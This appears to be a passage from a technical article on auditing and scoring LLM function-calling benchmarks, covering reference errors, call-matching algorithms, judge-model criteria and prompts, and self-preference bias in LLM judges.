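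|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | 42.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | 38.0% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 32.5% | 65.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 68.0% | 32.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.9% | 22.5% | 23.3% |

GLM-4.6 fell from first place to a tie for third with GPT-5.2, which had been last. Chen and colleagues say the repaired benchmark's rankings are "substantially better correlated" with human judgment. They give no coefficient, but calculating Spearman's rank correlation from the table gives 0.2 between the original scores and the human pass rates, and 0.97 after the repair. A value of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and a value of about 0 means they are unrelated.

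Those are correlations over five models, and the human pass rates are imprecise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 28 of 41 runs, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the order of the middle three could easily be different. The two scores also come from different tasks, because the human evaluators wrote new ones in the same simulated environments, with help from a language model, instead of using the repaired entries. They judged whether each run did what the user wanted without looking at any reference, which helps avoid penalizing valid alternatives.

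It is also hard to tell how much of the change came from the repair, because the scoring rules and the set of tasks changed at the same time. Four of the five original scores can't come from 200 entries (for example, 28.12% of 200 is 56.24, which isn't a whole number). They presumably include the harder variants of the base tasks that *CRITICTOOL* (2025) mentions in its description of V3. To isolate the effect of the repair, Chen and colleagues would have had to score the same runs with the old and the new references, changing nothing else.

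All the authors work at Eigen AI, which sells EigenData, a product for generating, auditing and repairing this kind of data. The company therefore benefits if readers conclude that existing benchmarks are badly broken and that EigenData fixes them. Readers can check many of the individual errors against the code printed in the examples, so those errors are more convincing than the overall total or the correlation.

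### Giving the model the correct history

Another way to limit ambiguity is to return the model to the reference conversation before every decision. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina et al., 2025) does this with 109 conversations that cover 86 functions. Human annotators wrote both the user and agent turns, in part to avoid favoring one developer's models. Each conversation is cut at every function call by the agent, which gives 506 test examples. The model sees the reference conversation up to the cut, including earlier calls and their results, and has to produce the next call.

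In one conversation, the user is a personal assistant who wants to book a flight from Manila to Naples for their boss. The agent finds flights to Naples, Italy, and the user says they meant Naples, Florida. A model taking the test has to make the next call after this misunderstanding and correction, even if it would have asked "Which Naples?" at the start.

Machine-learning researchers call this method teacher forcing. *TRACER* (2026), which studies how agents select tools, contrasts it with "free-running", in which the model's own calls go into the history, so an early error can cause later ones. ComplexEval is between the two, because the model plans its own calls but only correct calls return results.

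With teacher forcing, the model fails only one example for each bad call, and developers can see which decision it got wrong. An ambiguous choice also affects less of the test. If either of two airports is acceptable, the history given to every model includes the one the reference used, so only the call that chooses between them is ambiguous, and nobody has to delete the other airport from the results.

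But a score for separate decisions can be much higher than the share of tasks a model would complete. A model that gets each call right 90% of the time would finish only about 59% of five-call tasks without a mistake (0.9 to the fifth power). Alkhouli and colleagues partly correct for this by multiplying the scores of all the calls in a turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 45.4% on turns that need one call, 21.5% on turns that need two and 4.7% on turns that need three.

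Even the multiplied score doesn't show what a model does after it makes a mistake, because under teacher forcing the model never sees its own mistakes. *CRITICTOOL* reports that some models notice and correct their errors but most do this poorly, a difference that teacher forcing hides.

A correct history can also give the model help that it wouldn't have in practice. Alkhouli and colleagues warn that models may pick up the style of the reference calls, or learn which calls depend on which, and so do artificially well later in a conversation. They suggest this is one reason Llama 3.1 405B seemed to do better in longer conversations. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a test of assistants that process video and audio, replaced models' earlier answers with correct ones. The models quickly adopted the shorter format of those answers, and their scores rose, though not always by much.

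*When History Lies* (2026) adds misleading material to the history but keeps the request, the tools and the reference call the same. A model that does well with CONFETTI's clean histories could still fail this test.

CONFETTI doesn't run any functions. A model made up the function results while annotators wrote the conversations, and some of those results are impossible. In the Naples example, both flights land before they take off, and neither is on the date the user gave. The reference calls may also contain errors. When Alkhouli and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to check for invented parameter values, it accepted only 83.1% of the values in the human-written reference calls. We can't tell from that percentage alone whether the rejected values, about one in six, were problems in the references or mistakes by the judge.

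### Auditing the references

People therefore need to check the references before a judge uses them, since a judge that follows a wrong reference gives a wrong score. Fixed code has the same problem, as in a τ²-Bench task that Vaghasiya and colleagues examined. The user wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The correct answer is $708, but the reference is $1,628 because it includes the canceled reservations. The agent made all five expected calls and answered $708, but failed.

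Reading the runs took Vaghasiya and colleagues 89 hours for 496 tasks, or about 10.8 minutes per task. At that rate, an audit of all 1,000 ComplexFuncBench samples would take 180 hours, and an audit of the 100 originals would take 18. A reasonable procedure, which combines methods from several of these audits, is as follows:

1. **Compare the schemas with the code.** Check that each function accepts what its schema allows and does what its description promises, including for unusual inputs. This would catch the headlights that turn off on "auto".
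2. **Run the reference calls in order.** Each should fit its schema and return what the later calls need. For functions whose results change from day to day, use the recorded results.
3. **Trace every value to its source.** It should come from the user's request, a default in the schema or an earlier result. This would catch the hotel dates in the Melbourne task.
4. **Have someone solve the task without seeing the reference.** If their calls differ, a second person should decide whether the reference is wrong or the task has two valid answers. In a benchmark built like ComplexFuncBench, start with the originals, because a mistake in the order of calls will recur in all ten versions. Then sample the variations for wrong values.
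5. **Run several strong models and read the failures.** *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts failed runs into four groups: the agent failed, the scorer rejected a correct run, the task is broken, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. Start with tasks where several models give the same "wrong" answer.
6. **Read some of the passes too.** A model that books five nights in Melbourne matches the reference, so an audit of failures alone would never find that error.
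7. **Fix or remove the bad tasks, then rescore the saved runs.** Use the same scoring rules before and after, so that any change in the scores comes from the references. Publish the version number with the results. The Berkeley project's release notes, which SourceForge mirrors, list several corrections to its reference answers, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

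## Matching predicted calls to reference calls, step by step

ComplexEval scores a model while it works on the task. After each step, ComplexEval compares the model's calls with the reference calls, determines which are correct, and returns a search result or an error message for each one. The model gets information from Booking.com only through ComplexEval, so a wrong verdict affects the rest of the run as well as the score.

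Zhong and colleagues describe this sequence for each step:

1. Check the format of every call the model made.
2. Turn each remaining call, and each reference call, into a vector that represents its text.
3. Pair the model's calls with the reference calls.
4. Test whether the two calls in each pair are equivalent.
5. Send the model a response to each call and update the list of reference calls.

### Checking the format

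A call passes the format check if its function is on the task's list, all required parameters are present, and each value has the type the schema requires. If the call fails, the model receives an error message with the specific problem to fix. Zhong and colleagues included this feedback to see whether models can correct themselves.

The check catches a hotel search with no dates or a call to a function that the task doesn't offer. It can also catch a correct value of the wrong type. In the reference for the Melbourne hotel search, the latitude is text ("-37.81272149999999") and the radius is a number. If the schema uses the same types, a model that writes the latitude as a number will get an error, but it can add the quotation marks and try again.

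### Pairing the calls

Calls within a step have no order, so the scorer has to match each of the model's calls to a reference call. ComplexEval joins the function name and parameters of each call into one string and gives it to bge-large-en-v1.5, a model that converts text into a vector, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, and lower if they don't.

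This gives a grid of similarities, one for each combination of a predicted call and a reference call. A simple way to choose pairs is greedily: take the most similar pair, set both calls aside, and repeat. ComplexEval instead uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity:

$$(i, j) = \text{HungarianMatch}(-\mathbf{e}_p \times \mathbf{e}_g^T)$$

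Here **e**ₚ and **e**_g contain the embeddings of the predicted and reference calls, and their product is the grid. The minus sign is there because the algorithm looks for the lowest total.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose the model makes calls p0 and p1, the reference calls are g0 and g1, and the similarities (invented for this example) are as follows:

| | g0 | g1 |
|---|---|---|
| p0 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
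| p1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The greedy method pairs p0 with g0 first, because 0.95 is the highest number. That leaves p1 with g1, for a total of 0.95 + 0.80 = 1.75. The Hungarian algorithm pairs p0 with g1 and p1 with g0, for a total of 0.94 + 0.94 = 1.88.

Whether the pairing with the higher total is better depends on the content of the calls. Suppose g0 is a search for New York hotels on 15 December and g1 is the same search for 22 December. If p0 is the model's search for the 22nd and p1 is its search for the 15th, the Hungarian pairing is right. The greedy method would compare each search with the reference call for the wrong date, so two correct calls would fail.

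Now suppose p0 is the search for the 15th, with "NY" in place of "New York", and p1 is a mistake that resembles g0. The Hungarian algorithm still pairs p0 with g1. The judge compares a search for the 15th with one for the 22nd and correctly finds that they differ. So p0 fails even though it is equivalent to g0, because the judge never compares those two calls.

Even an exact copy of a reference call can lose its partner if pairing comes before exact matching, which is the order that Zhong and colleagues describe. If p0 is identical to g0, their similarity is 1. The Hungarian algorithm will still separate them if

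$$s(p_0, g_1) + s(p_1, g_0) > 1 + s(p_1, g_1)$$

where *s* is the similarity. With 0.97 and 0.97 on the left and 0.90 for the last term, the totals are 1.94 and 1.90, and the exact copy fails.

A benchmark builder can prevent this by accepting exact copies first and pairing only what is left. The builder can also have the judge compare every predicted call with every reference call to the same function, then choose the pairing with the most accepted pairs. This takes more judge calls, and each extra comparison is another chance for a false acceptance.

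Zhong and colleagues don't report how often calls are mispaired. Such errors are probably uncommon, because the average step in a reference path has only about 1.6 calls, and a step with one predicted call and one reference call has only one possible pairing. Parallel calls to the same function are the most likely to be mispaired. Ma and colleagues, who paired parallel calls by position when they reused ComplexFuncBench runs, had to drop 30 wrong argument values, about 3% of those they had collected, because they couldn't match such calls in order.

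### Three tests of equivalence

Once the calls are in pairs, ComplexEval has three ways to accept a pair:

- **Exact match.** The two calls are identical.
- **Same response.** The API returns identical results for both calls.
- **Judge model.** GPT-4o decides that the calls mean the same thing, after reading the conversation, the function descriptions and a list of differences to ignore.

The response test is useful because it doesn't need a rule for every case. It can detect that leaving out `adults=1` changes nothing without being given the default value.

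But identical responses don't always mean that two calls are equivalent. Searches for two different museums, both misspelled, might each return an empty list. Equivalent calls can also get different responses, for example if a price changes between the two requests or the API puts a new identifier in each result. The judge can still accept those calls, but no later step corrects the response test when it wrongly accepts a pair.

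### What the model receives

When ComplexEval accepts a call, it sends the model the response that the annotators recorded for the reference call. This gives every model the same data to continue with, but a model whose call was wrongly accepted doesn't see the consequences of its mistake. Suppose a model searches for hotels within 50 km of Fitzroy Gardens and the judge wrongly treats this as equivalent to 10 km. The model receives the list for 10 km, picks a hotel near the gardens and completes the task, although with the real function it might have sent the friend to a distant suburb.

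When ComplexEval rejects a correctly formatted call, it sends the same error message whatever the mistake. After a false rejection, a model that wrote "Melbourne, Australia" where the reference has "Melbourne" might try the shorter name, which would match, or it might conclude that the city was wrong and change it. Retrying can therefore repair a false rejection, but it also gives a model with a wrong call more chances to get past the judge.

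In *SHANKS*, Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used ComplexFuncBench to test voice assistants and found that retries made a large difference. They trained their models on half of the tasks and tested them on the other 500, with spoken versions of the requests. GPT-4o did all the matching, and a call that didn't match returned a generic error message.

| Assistant | Reference calls matched | Tasks completed |
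|---|---|---|
| Waits until the user has finished speaking | 86.5% | 63.2% |
| Makes calls while the user is speaking | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Starts early, then continues after the user has finished | 90.0% | 62.3% |

Chiang and colleagues found that the second assistant seldom retried a failed call, while the first was more likely to. The third kept only the successful early calls and then switched to the first assistant's method, which brought the success rate back up. Because training exposed the assistants to the benchmark, their scores aren't comparable with those of models that had never seen it.

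### Carrying reference calls forward

A model may need three steps for something that the reference path does in two. ComplexEval allows for this by keeping unmatched reference calls on the list:

$$g_{t+1} = (g_t - g_t^{\text{success}}) + G_{t+1}$$

Here *g*ₜ is the list at step *t*, *g*ₜ^success contains the reference calls that the model has just matched, and *G*ₜ₊₁ contains the calls in the next step of the reference path. In the Melbourne task, a model that forgot to look up Fitzroy Gardens at the start could catch up like this:

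| Model's step | Reference calls on the list | Calls the model gets right | Calls carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sydney lookup, Melbourne lookup, Fitzroy Gardens lookup | Sydney lookup, Melbourne lookup | Fitzroy Gardens lookup |
| 2 | Fitzroy Gardens lookup, flight search, hotel search | Fitzroy Gardens lookup, flight search | hotel search |
| 3 | hotel search, first taxi calls | hotel search | first taxi calls |

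The scoring does not penalize a model for making a call at a later step than in the reference. This matters for models like Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B, which averaged 4.47 and 4.28 steps, compared with 3.26 for the references.

The rule is stricter when a model makes a call early. Suppose a user names a museum in the request, but the annotators put the museum lookup in the second step. A model that looks it up in the first step has done nothing wrong, but it gets an error because the call isn't on the list yet, and it has to make the same call again later. The annotators can avoid this by putting every call in the earliest step where its arguments are available.

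The description of the rule is slightly inconsistent. In the text, ComplexEval adds the next step's references when a call matches, but in the pseudocode it adds them after every step, even if the model got nothing right. The pseudocode version gives the pairing algorithm a longer list, with more opportunities to pair a call with the wrong reference.

### Call accuracy and success rate

ComplexEval reports two scores for function calling. The success rate is the share of tasks that the model completes. Call accuracy pools the calls from all *N* tasks:

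$$\text{Call accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i}$$

where *c*ᵢ is the number of correct calls in task *i* and *n*ᵢ is the total number of calls. Zhong and colleagues don't say whether *n*ᵢ counts the model's calls or the reference calls, but their results show that it is the reference calls. The 150 attraction tasks have 540 reference calls, and every model's score on them corresponds to a whole number out of 540. For example, GPT-4o's 87.59% is 473 calls and Claude 3.5 Haiku's 75.37% is 407. The models didn't all make the same number of calls, so the denominator would have varied if it had counted their own.

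Call accuracy is therefore the share of reference calls that the model eventually matches. Unnecessary calls and failed attempts don't lower it. The earlier hotel run, with its repeated search and badly formatted booking, would score 100%, because it matched all three reference calls. A developer who cares about a model's cost or speed would need to report the number of failed calls separately.

Neither score depends on the model's final answer. GPT-4o grades the answer separately for completeness and correctness, each on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-4o itself had the highest call accuracy in the original test but scored 1.66 for completeness, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.80 despite completing far fewer tasks.

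### Live responses and expired dates

Most of ComplexEval works from recorded data, but the response test appears to use the live API. The setup instructions in zai-org's *Complex Function Calling Benchmark (ComplexFuncBench)*, the project's code repository, include subscribing to the Booking API on RapidAPI, a marketplace for APIs, "to enable response-based evaluation". This wording also suggests the test is optional. If so, two teams could get different scores for the same model because only one had a subscription.

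The travel dates have passed, because the prompt that Zhong and colleagues used to create the task variations asked for dates between 1 November and 30 December 2024. Booking.com's documentation, *Demand API (3.2)*, requires a check-in date within the next 500 days. ComplexFuncBench uses a different, third-party interface, which may handle old dates differently but can hardly return the rooms and prices available in December 2024.

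What this does to the scores depends on which responses the test compares:

- **If it sends both calls to the live API,** both may return the same error about the date. The test could then treat them as equivalent, even if one searches within 10 km and the other within 50 km. This would inflate scores.
- **If it compares the live response with the recorded one,** they will almost never match for dated searches. More pairs will then depend on the judge, which has its own instruction to ignore omitted defaults.

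The paper defines the test as a comparison of the responses to the two calls but doesn't specify whether either response comes from a recording. Anyone who runs the benchmark today can find out by giving the test two hotel searches with different radii and the original dates. If the test accepts them, the simplest solution is to turn it off for functions that take dates. Location lookups don't have this problem. Exact matching and the judge don't either, because they don't contact the API.

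Moving all the dates forward would be harder, because the annotators would need to record new responses, remove ambiguous results again, and replace the identifiers that later calls copy from earlier results. The new dates would eventually expire too.

### The January 2025 results

Zhong and colleagues tested 12 models, all now old. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and limited each output to 2,048 tokens.

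| Model | Success rate | Success rate on cross-domain tasks | Call accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0% | 57.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 42.8% | 80.6% |
| GLM-4-Long | 57.1% | 40.5% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.5% | 41.8% | 71.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.8% | 38.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40.1% | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 20.1% | 10.5% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 9.4% | 2.0% | 28.0% |
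| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.0% | 1.0% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7% | 1.5% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The paper's text gives GLM-4-9B a success rate of 8.4%, but the results for the five categories add up to 94 of 1,000 tasks, so 9.4% is correct.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were only five tasks apart overall, too close to say which was better, but their strengths clearly differed. Claude led by 14 points on cross-domain tasks, while GPT-4o led on hotels (70.0% against 54.7%) and attractions (82.0% against 69.3%). GLM-4-Long led the next model by just two flight tasks and one car-rental task, although Zhong and colleagues say it excelled in both categories.

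Mistakes tended to occur in the same tasks. If each of GPT-4o's calls had an independent 80.6% chance of being right, it would have completed about 34% of five-call tasks, but it completed 60.5% of all tasks. In each task it failed, it missed an average of about 2.5 reference calls. One would expect this when a rejected call leaves the model without the identifier its next call needs.

The error analysis covers the four models with the best results among closed and open models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GLM-4-Long and Qwen2.5-72B. It divides errors into five types:

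- **Function error:** calling a wrong or invalid function.
- **Missing parameter:** leaving out an essential parameter. This made up 11.0% of GLM-4-Long's errors and was less common in the others.
- **Hallucination:** making up a value that the user didn't provide.
- **Value error:** giving a parameter the wrong value. This was the main problem for all four models.
- **Stopping early:** answering the user before making all the necessary calls. This made up 21.0% of GPT-4o's errors and 19.7% of Claude's.

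Some parameters were much harder than others. Hotel filters use codes such as `facility::433` for a pool, and a model has to infer that it must call another function to get the code. GLM-4-Long got more than 40% of filter values wrong. Qwen2.5-72B failed on 38.1% of `legs` values, which list the origin, destination and date of each flight in a trip with several stops. Claude and GPT-4o often copied the wrong `slug`, a text identifier for an attraction, from an earlier result.

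A value error means only that ComplexEval didn't accept the value, so some value errors may be false rejections. There were probably few among the codes and slugs, where a different string usually identifies a different thing. The rejections of city names and addresses are less certain, because the judge has to decide whether a difference in wording matters. Ma and colleagues' check of mismatched values doesn't settle this, because they studied different runs and didn't use ComplexEval's judge to select the values.

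### Newer runs

The leaderboard in the project's repository still lists the original 12 models. AgentSuite, a group on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, has published a larger set of runs, *complex func bench trajectories*, with 1,000 tasks for each of 30 entries. The entries cover 25 models, five of which appear twice, with their "thinking" mode on and off. The newest models include GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

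The dataset's page doesn't give overall scores, but each run has a verdict of 0 or 1, so a model's success rate is the average of its verdicts. The files also include the messages, the number of reference calls matched and the type of error. The longest run has 108 messages, far more than a typical reference path would need.

For example, DeepSeek-R1-0528 completed 15 of its first 17 tasks, all of which were attraction tasks with two reference calls. Both failures were requests for Madame Tussauds tickets, one for Orlando and one for London, and the scorer returned the message "Parameter id value is not correct in prediction." The model made the first call correctly in both cases, so each run counts as one correct call out of two. It completed the same request for Hong Kong.

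The error message doesn't show whether the identifier belonged to the wrong attraction or to a different ticket for the right attraction. If it was a different ticket, the reference may be ambiguous. The two failures come from versions of one original task, so the same flaw could easily affect both. Someone would have to read the runs to find out.

A model can make the right calls without giving a fully correct answer. In another example, a request for popular attractions in Nottingham, DeepSeek-R1 passed because it matched both reference calls, but GPT-4o-style grading of its final answer gave it 1 out of 2 for correctness.

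These runs are not directly comparable with the January 2025 results. DeepSeek-R1 had a limit of 16,384 output tokens, eight times the original limit, which matters for a model that writes out long reasoning before it makes a call. The newest models also came out well after the travel dates had passed, so a live response test would have worked differently than in 2024. AgentSuite did include the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from the original test. Comparing that model's new success rate with the original 60.5% would be a good first check on whether the benchmark still gives similar scores.

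### Matching by text overlap

A benchmark can also accept differences in wording without a judge. *UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts seven public benchmarks to a common format and scores predicted calls with two tests. The first puts the predicted and reference calls in a standard form and checks for an exact match. If there is none, the second accepts the predicted call when its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.7.

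ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts have in common, in the same order but not necessarily next to each other. In its usual balanced form, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{w_p + w_g}$$

where *L* is the length of the longest shared sequence of words, and *w*ₚ and *w*_g are the number of words in the prediction and the reference. The table applies this formula and the 0.7 threshold to some place names:

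| Reference | Model's value | ROUGE-L | Result | Same place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | NY | 0 | fail | yes |
| Melbourne | Melbourne, Australia | 0.67 | fail | yes |
| Narita International Airport | Tokyo Narita International Airport | 0.86 | pass | yes |
| Melbourne Airport | Melbourne International Airport | 0.80 | pass | no |

Two correct values fail and a wrong airport passes. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would reject the wrong airport and still accept Narita, but a wrong airport could still pass if the two names being compared were slightly longer.

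The text-overlap test is riskier if it compares all the arguments of a call at once. The Melbourne hotel search has five parameters. If each name and each value counts as one word, a call with the wrong departure date still shares nine of its ten words with the reference, so it scores 0.9 and passes. A builder who uses text overlap should apply it to one value at a time, and only to free text. Dates and identifiers should match exactly once they are standardized.

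Text overlap costs almost nothing, gives the same result every time, and doesn't change when a company updates or withdraws its model. Liang and colleagues report strict and flexible versions of argument accuracy separately, so readers can see how much of a score depends on the flexible test. ComplexEval's two main scores combine exact matches with the judge's decisions. Its results would be more informative if they also showed how many calls passed only because of the judge.

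Another weakness in UniToolCall's formulas is that strict argument accuracy lets two predicted calls match the same reference call. Each predicted call counts as correct if it matches any reference call, so if the reference calls look up Sydney and Melbourne and the model looks up Sydney twice, it gets full marks. ComplexEval's one-to-one pairing would accept only one of the Sydney lookups and leave the Melbourne reference call unmatched.

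UniToolCall's denominator also differs. It includes every call the model makes, so unnecessary calls lower the score. Its "strict precision" checks only the number of calls and the function names, so a model could score 100% even if every city and date in its calls were wrong. Liang and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 93.0% on this measure in single-turn tasks.

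## Choosing and instructing the judge model

When two calls differ in wording, ComplexEval's verdict depends on a one-page prompt and GPT-4o's response to it. The prompt contains the function list, the conversation and the two calls, labeled only "Function call 1" and "Function call 2", so the labels don't show which one is the reference.

### ComplexEval's five criteria

Zhong and colleagues give the judge five criteria for equivalence. Each criterion works for some common cases, but a judge that applied them literally would also accept some wrong calls. GPT-4o may avoid many of these mistakes because it can read the conversation.

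| Criterion | A case it settles | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A value can be in another language | "America" and "アメリカ" | "Munich" and "Monaco", which is also the Italian name for Munich |
| A value can take another form with the same meaning | "New York" and "NY" | "Mexico" and "Mexico City", which look like the prompt's own pair, "Shanghai" and "Shanghai City" |
| A location can have a country suffix or not | "Melbourne" and "Melbourne, Australia" | "Sydney" and "Sydney, Canada", when the user means the Australian city |
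| Parameters can come in any order | a flight search that lists the destination before the origin | a flight search with the origin and destination swapped |
| A call can omit a parameter that equals its default | a hotel search without `adults=1` | the same search, if the schema is wrong and the API assumes two adults |

The criterion about country suffixes has a confusing example. It treats "Van Gogh Museum, Amsterdam" and "Van Gogh Museum" as equivalent, but Amsterdam is a city. A judge that follows the example will ignore missing cities too. This is harmless for the Van Gogh Museum but not for Madame Tussauds, which has branches in London, Orlando and Hong Kong.

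Sometimes only the country distinguishes two places with the same name. Under the criterion, "Sydney" is equivalent to both "Sydney, Australia" and "Sydney, Canada", although those two are not equivalent to each other.

The prompt's example for parameter order is `add(1, 2)` and `add(2, 1)`, which give the same result only because addition works in either order. With subtraction, the results would be −1 and 1. The example also differs from the calls in ComplexFuncBench, whose arguments all have names. It swaps two values, and swapping the origin and destination in a flight search would return flights in the wrong direction.

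The criterion about defaults is sound as long as the schema is right, but code can fill in defaults more reliably than a judge can. Ma and colleagues found that judges often reject correct default values even when the schema they are given states the default.

All five criteria are reasons to accept a call, and none mentions identifiers, dates or numbers. Yet Zhong and colleagues sort the benchmark's parameters into 13 types, including tokens, keys, dates and ages, and only the location type is mainly free text. The examples for the first three criteria are all place names, so the judge has to infer that `MEL.CITY` and `MEL.AIRPORT` don't count as "different forms". The prompt gives one sample reason for rejecting a call, that it lacks a parameter the other call has, but the criterion about defaults sometimes allows this.

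The output format puts the verdict before the reason. A language model writes its output in order, so a reason that comes after the verdict can't improve the verdict. The prompt in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* has the judge reason step by step before answering YES or NO. It also labels the reference call as the ground truth.

### A rule for each type of argument

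A benchmark builder can prevent most of these mistakes by comparing the calls one argument at a time and using the judge only for free text. Code can handle the rest:

| Type of value | Examples from ComplexFuncBench | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier or code | a flight's token, an attraction's `slug`, `MEL.CITY` | identical |
| Fixed option | `sort_by="popularity"` | identical |
| Date or time | 2024-11-22, 08:00 | identical after conversion to one format |
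| Count | two travelers, a child aged 8 | same number |
| Measurement | the latitude of Fitzroy Gardens | same within a stated tolerance |
| List | hotel filters, the flights in `legs` | same items, in the same order only if the schema gives the order a meaning |
| Free text | "Van Gogh Museum" | same thing, in the judge's opinion |

Measurements need a tolerance because a model may round them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grader that penalized "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". In the Melbourne task, shortening the latitude to −37.8127 would move the centre of the hotel search by about two metres, which makes no practical difference when the search radius is 10 km.

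Other benchmarks already give their judges rules for particular types. In *Date Fragments* (2025), a study of how models process dates, the judge accepts a date in any format if the day, month and year all match. In *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark about documents that change over time, code extracts the dates from the reference answer, and the judge checks each one separately from the rest of the meaning. The judge also has to copy the words in the model's answer that express the date, so a person can easily check its verdict.

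Place names are harder to write rules for. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), verdicts from the judge Qwen2.5-72B correlated with human verdicts at 0.90 on numbers but only 0.77 on places. *RENDER* (2026), an evaluation of language models' memory, lets its judge accept "Denver" for "Denver, CO" and other standardized names if it is clear what they refer to, but requires it to reject "John" when the reference is "John Smith".

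*RENDER* also tells the judge to choose "incorrect" when in doubt. This prevents some false acceptances but causes more false rejections, and the score doesn't show how many verdicts were doubtful. Anthropic recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information, and using a separate judge for each dimension of a task.

### A stricter prompt

The following prompt compares one argument at a time. Code fills in defaults and standardizes dates beforehand. The prompt still includes a rule for identifiers and numbers, in case any reach the judge.

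```text
Decide whether a predicted value means the same as a reference value.
You will receive the function's schema, the conversation, the
argument's name, the reference value and the predicted value.

- Identifiers, codes, dates, times and numbers: SAME only if identical.
- Free text: SAME if both values refer to the same thing. Wording,
  spelling and language may differ.
- Place names with an added or missing city, region or country: SAME
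  only if the conversation shows that both mean the same place.
- Treat the reference as correct and do not add requirements to it.
- If the conversation and schema do not settle it: CANNOT TELL.

Write one sentence of reasoning, then SAME, DIFFERENT or CANNOT TELL.
```

A call passes if every argument is SAME and fails if any argument is DIFFERENT. In all other cases the result is CANNOT TELL.

The table applies both sets of instructions to three pairs of calls. The calls in each pair differ only in the argument shown, and the Portland request is invented.

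| Request | Reference call | Predicted call | ComplexEval's criteria | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel near Fitzroy Gardens, Melbourne | `Location_to_Lat_Long`, "Fitzroy Gardens, Melbourne" | "Fitzroy Gardens, Melbourne, Australia" | equivalent | SAME |
| The best flight from Sydney to Melbourne | `Search_Flights` to `MEL.CITY` | `Search_Flights` to `MEL.AIRPORT` | unclear | DIFFERENT |
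| A flight from Boston to Portland | `Search_Flight_Location`, "Portland" | "Portland, Maine" | probably equivalent | CANNOT TELL |

The flight search to `MEL.AIRPORT` is wrong because it would leave out flights to Avalon. The Portland request could mean Maine or Oregon, so the task is at fault and the builder should rewrite it. The instructions call for these answers, but a real judge could still get them wrong, so the builder has to test any such prompt against human labels.

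A scorer like ComplexEval can't simply set doubtful pairs aside, because the model needs a search result or an error message to continue. If there are only a few such pairs, the builder can pause those runs until a person decides. Alternatively, the builder can finish each run twice, once with the call accepted and once with it rejected, and report both scores.

### GPT-4o as author, judge and competitor

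ComplexFuncBench used GPT-4o to help write the benchmark and to judge matches, and also tested it as one of the models. GPT-4o scored just below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the judge was even slightly lenient toward GPT-4o's calls, Claude's true lead was larger than reported.

Some judge models favor their own outputs, a tendency researchers call self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after controlling for output quality. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families. In a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, the bias was equivalent to a score difference of about 0.02. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor models that behave like them, even outside their own family.

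Hiding the models' names from the judge is weak protection against bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding them removed only about 8% of the bias. ComplexEval's prompt also leaves out the name of the model under test.

Most research on self-preference has judges rank answers or give them points. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied yes-or-no verdicts, which are closer to call matching. They had 12 models judge each other's outputs and their own on criteria that code could check. For each judge, they calculated

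$$R = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that the judge passes}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. When the criteria were simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were statistically significant. The ratios were much higher when judges had to decide whether a program would pass a given test, at 1.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct overall, so a judge can be accurate overall and still be much worse at catching its own mistakes.

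A judge model probably favors its own wrong answers partly because it misunderstands the problem again when judging. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found harmful self-preference mainly on items that the judge itself answered badly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) tested this explanation by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers 39.1% of its vote on average, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. About half of the earlier findings that the paper reproduced lost statistical significance.

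Much of the apparent favoritism therefore comes from the judge's own trouble with hard questions. This can still distort a benchmark, because a judge that passes wrong answers on certain questions mostly helps the models that fail those questions, and the judge's own model is likely to be one of them.

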